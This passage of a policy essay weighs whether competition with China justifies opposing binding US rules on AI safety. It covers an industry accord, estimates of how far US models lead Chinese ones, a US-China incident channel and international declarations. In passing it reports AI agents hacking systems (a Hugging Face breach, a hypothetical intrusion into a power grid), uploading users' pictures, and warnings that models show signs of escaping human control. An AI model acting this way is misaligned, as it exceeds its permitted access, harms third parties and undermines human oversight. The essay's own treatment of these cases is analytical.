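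Congress could do the same by leaving state laws in force until equivalent federal duties take effect. Companies would eventually get their single set of rules, and the public would not have to rely on the accord in the meantime. Congress could settle disputes between companies and officials over what counts as equivalent by naming the state duties that each federal rule replaces.

### Turning the accord into law

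The accord acknowledges that its steps might one day belong in law. Two days after the signing, Warner promised to keep pushing his bill but expected Congress to stay away until after the midterms (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Schatz wanted Congress to work on AI safety between the election and the start of the new Congress.

By early December, Congress had not turned the accord into law, and nobody appears to have introduced a bill to do so. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democratic control should make it easier for Warner to get a hearing, but he would still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes. To win that support, he would probably have to accept some form of preemption.

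Copying the accord into a statute would achieve little unless Congress also filled the accord's gaps. The Illinois law already fills most of them, so Congress could use it as a starting point.

The companies can make some of the accord's promises legally enforceable without waiting for Congress. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and its attorney general can fine them for failing to. Anthropic, for example, could add the accord's promises of an auditor and a board committee to its framework, which would make them enforceable where they concern catastrophic risks. It could remove them later but would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

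## The argument from competition with China

Trump's main objection to binding AI rules is that they would help China, and he repeated it several times in the days around the signing. On 26 September, the day after Xi Jinping's visit ended, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He said people who wanted brakes were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". He compared their fears to climate change and the Russia investigation, both of which he calls hoaxes.

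On the morning of the signing, he said of AI, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." Rugaber and colleagues report that he described a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place".

Trump has not set the argument out step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. The race has one winner.
2. Binding rules would slow American companies materially.
3. China would not slow down equally.
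4. The United States would lose more by slowing down than it loses through weaker safeguards.

The argument could hold without the first premise, because coming second might be very damaging even if it were not fatal. But it needs the second premise, because rules that barely slow anyone down don't put the lead at risk.

### Whether the race has one winner

In most industries the runner-up does fine. The best reason to think AI is different is that AI increasingly helps build better AI. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. If that feedback gets stronger, the leader could use each model to build the next one sooner, and a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could catch up. A government with such a lead might also be able to fix the flaws in its own computer systems while exploiting those in everyone else's.

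So far the gap has shrunk instead. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports estimates by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial data company, that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year, by 9% in May and by 6% in June. There is no sign of a runaway leader in these figures, though one could still emerge, since the feedback may only be starting.

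The United States and China may also be competing in more than one race. Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the United States bet on frontier models and could be losing ground to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each country could claim to have won if the United States had the most capable model but most of the world's businesses used Chinese ones.

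### How far ahead the United States is

Assessments differ on whether the United States leads China by "a lot." The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. Bloomberg Intelligence was more impressed by GLM-5.2, which had topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents.

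By October the difference had fallen to around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper and CAISI is part of the US government, so each has some reason to favor its own figure. But both figures could be right, because a small difference in scores can correspond to a large difference in ability. Suppose an American model answers 97 questions out of 100 correctly and a Chinese model answers 94. The Chinese model scores only about 3% lower but makes twice as many mistakes. If American models took eight months to get from 94 to 97, the Chinese model is also eight months behind.

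CAISI compares models that companies have released to the public. The leading American companies have stronger models that they use internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face hack, so the true American lead may be larger. Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

The clearest American advantage is computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, American companies rely on plentiful Nvidia chips, at great expense, while Chinese companies use leaner methods that may reduce performance somewhat.

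American companies can also raise far more money. Z.ai, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025, was worth $65 billion in mid-July. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

Trump has been willing to give up some of the US advantage in chips. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Chinese officials have at times discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's products, so the effect may have been small. Still, someone who believes that coming second in the AI race amounts to losing should probably worry more about selling China better chips than about asking OpenAI for an audit.

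The US lead over China in AI narrowed even while the country had no binding federal rules for frontier safety. It might have narrowed faster with such rules.

### What rules would cost

Nobody seems to have measured how much audits and incident reports would slow an American developer. The financial cost is probably minor. Anthropic's deal with Accenture works out at about $200 million a year, which is a lot for an audit but little next to the at least $30 billion that Basu reports OpenAI was seeking in a single funding round.

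Delays matter more when American companies are racing China, and different rules cause different kinds of delay. A waiting period before release delays each model once, while a rule that slows research causes a delay that grows every year. The table starts from an American lead of 240 days, roughly CAISI's estimate, and assumes that China keeps its present pace and that American companies would have kept their lead without the rules. The slowdown figures are hypothetical.

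| Effect on American companies | Lead after one year | Lead after three years |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 240 days | 240 days |
| Every public release comes 45 days later | 195 days | 195 days |
| Progress is 5% slower | 222 days | 185 days |
| Progress is 20% slower | 167 days | 21 days |

The 45 days are the minimum review period in Senator Warner's bill. Even this overstates how much a review would slow a company, because the company could keep using the model for its own research while the board examined it, and could run its own tests at the same time. An incident report would take even less time, since engineers have to investigate the incident anyway and the only added work is writing it up.

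A 20% slowdown, however, would use up nearly the whole lead in three years. People who fear regulation usually have this kind of slowdown in mind, caused by a board that keeps asking for more evidence or a company that avoids a promising experiment because its lawyers can't tell whether the rules allow it. Meta withheld some of its models from Europe in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation there. A rule that imposes little burden when Congress passes it can also become more burdensome later, and officials get more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a safe one.

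Competition with China is an argument against some rules but not others. It is hard to apply to audits because Trump asked for one in the accord, which he should not have done if it would make the United States lose the race. A law requiring the same audit would add publication, a deadline and a penalty, which would take little time away from research.

### Whether China would slow down

China already has binding rules on AI. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment and register their models with the internet regulator before offering chatbots to the Chinese public. The rules mostly concern political content and exempt research that doesn't serve the public, so they would probably not have covered a test like OpenAI's in July. But they are stricter about release than any American federal law, and Chinese companies caught up while obeying them.

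On 3 November China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). These standards could cover training and internal testing, which the 2023 rules leave out. But these are only plans, and China's cabinet put a general AI law on its legislative agenda in both 2023 and 2024 without producing one.

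Also in November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

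An essay does not bind any company, and while it is behind, China has an interest in encouraging an American slowdown. But Qiushi's main readers are party officials, and a government that only wanted to fool foreigners would have little reason to alarm its own officials. According to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), Xi also said in September that AI must develop under human control, while Trump was dismissing the danger.

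None of this shows that China would match an American slowdown. Its companies are gaining ground and have a strong reason to keep going, and outsiders can't easily check what happens inside a Chinese data center. The third premise is therefore probably true if the United States slows down alone and asks for nothing in return. Trump does not want to negotiate. He said on 26 September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." It is therefore unknown whether the premise would still be true after a negotiation.

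### The incident channel

The White House announced that the two governments had agreed during Xi's visit to a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirmed the channel and the dialogue.

The White House said both countries would call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the Chinese government's statement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (International Business Times, 2026), uses "AI" throughout.

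Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A channel could be useful if, for example, an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might reasonably suspect the National Security Agency. American officials could quickly explain that it was an accident, name the servers involved and say when the AI company had stopped the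 agent.

Washington can send that message only if it knows about the incident, and neither the accord nor the Super Intelligence Force can make a company report one. A hotline between governments therefore depends on how well incidents are reported inside each country. Reporting rules would help the United States avoid a crisis with China. This reason for binding rules is missing from the argument from competition.

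Trump was unenthusiastic about even this limited channel, which his own administration had negotiated. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading", he told reporters on the day of the signing. "Why would I want to do anything?" But the channel gives away no technology, and the leading country is more likely to have to explain what its agents did, because it has more of them running and more that can break into computer systems.

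### The statements the two powers did not sign

Other governments were asking for more. On 21 September, before leaders gathered at the United Nations General Assembly, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which states that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It calls on companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

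The statement launched with 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Many accounts instead describe it as a statement by 22 countries and the Commission. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) counted 21 countries the day after the launch, and the statement stayed open to others. The signers included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign.

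The proposed institution is meant to address the problem in the third premise. Each power could slow down more safely if it could check that the other had done so, as inspectors do under some arms control treaties. But the signatory countries train few of the world's most capable models, so on this question they can offer little more than a meeting place and some trusted inspectors.

Nine governments and nine companies went further on 9 November with the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). In it, developers commit to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, a promise the accord does not contain. They also commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, under those authorities' oversight. France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which were all missing from the September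 list, signed the declaration.

The United States and China again did not sign the declaration, but Anthropic and OpenAI did. It is no more enforceable than the accord, so the companies risked little by signing. Even so, two of the companies that Trump says he is protecting from government oversight have publicly accepted such oversight in principle, and they presumably do not expect to lose their business to DeepSeek because of it.

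### Speed, caution and "winning safely"

Defenders of speed have a better argument than the one Trump usually makes. If American companies slow down, many people will switch to Chinese open-weight models. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them, add a monitor or stop others from removing the safeguards. By that reasoning, a strict American rule could make the world less safe. The leading country also has the most influence over any international standards, and if the United States fell behind, it would have little to offer China in exchange for restraint.

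Critics of the race, such as Pascal, blame it for unsafe decisions. OpenAI's conduct before the hack supports their view, because its executives kept to the release schedule despite the warnings about unmonitored tests. The competitors most likely to beat OpenAI to market were other American companies.

Trump's argument leaves out competition among the American AI companies themselves. If a federal law bound all of them, none would fall behind the others by obeying it.

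The fourth premise depends on how two risks compare. In another invented example, a rule raises the chance that China takes the lead by two percentage points and lowers the chance of a catastrophic loss of control by one point. The rule is worth having if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as losing the lead. If the rule instead raises China's chances by a fifth of a point, it is worth having even if the catastrophe would be only a quarter as bad as losing the lead.

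Nobody knows how large either risk is. Trump treats the danger of losing control of AI as a hoax, and on that view almost any delay is unjustified. Loss of control has so far done modest but real harm, much of it to Americans, including Hugging Face, the State Department and users whose pictures OpenAI's agents uploaded. A Chinese lead could do far more harm, especially if it extended to weapons and hacking, but that harm has not happened, and its likelihood depends on how much a particular rule would slow development.

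Amodei accepts part of Trump's argument. He wants America to win, and at the signing he spoke of winning "safely". In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argued for keeping advanced chips away from China so that the United States and its allies would stay ahead. Restricting China's supply of chips would lengthen the American lead, and the companies could use some of that time to work on alignment.

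Amodei has in mind an extra year or two for alignment, but CAISI estimates the American lead at eight months, so his plan depends on tighter chip controls, an understanding with China, or both. Trump has loosened chip controls and shown little interest in an understanding. Competition with China is therefore a serious objection to a long American slowdown, but a poor one to yearly audits and 72-hour incident reports, which the United States could require now without China's agreement.
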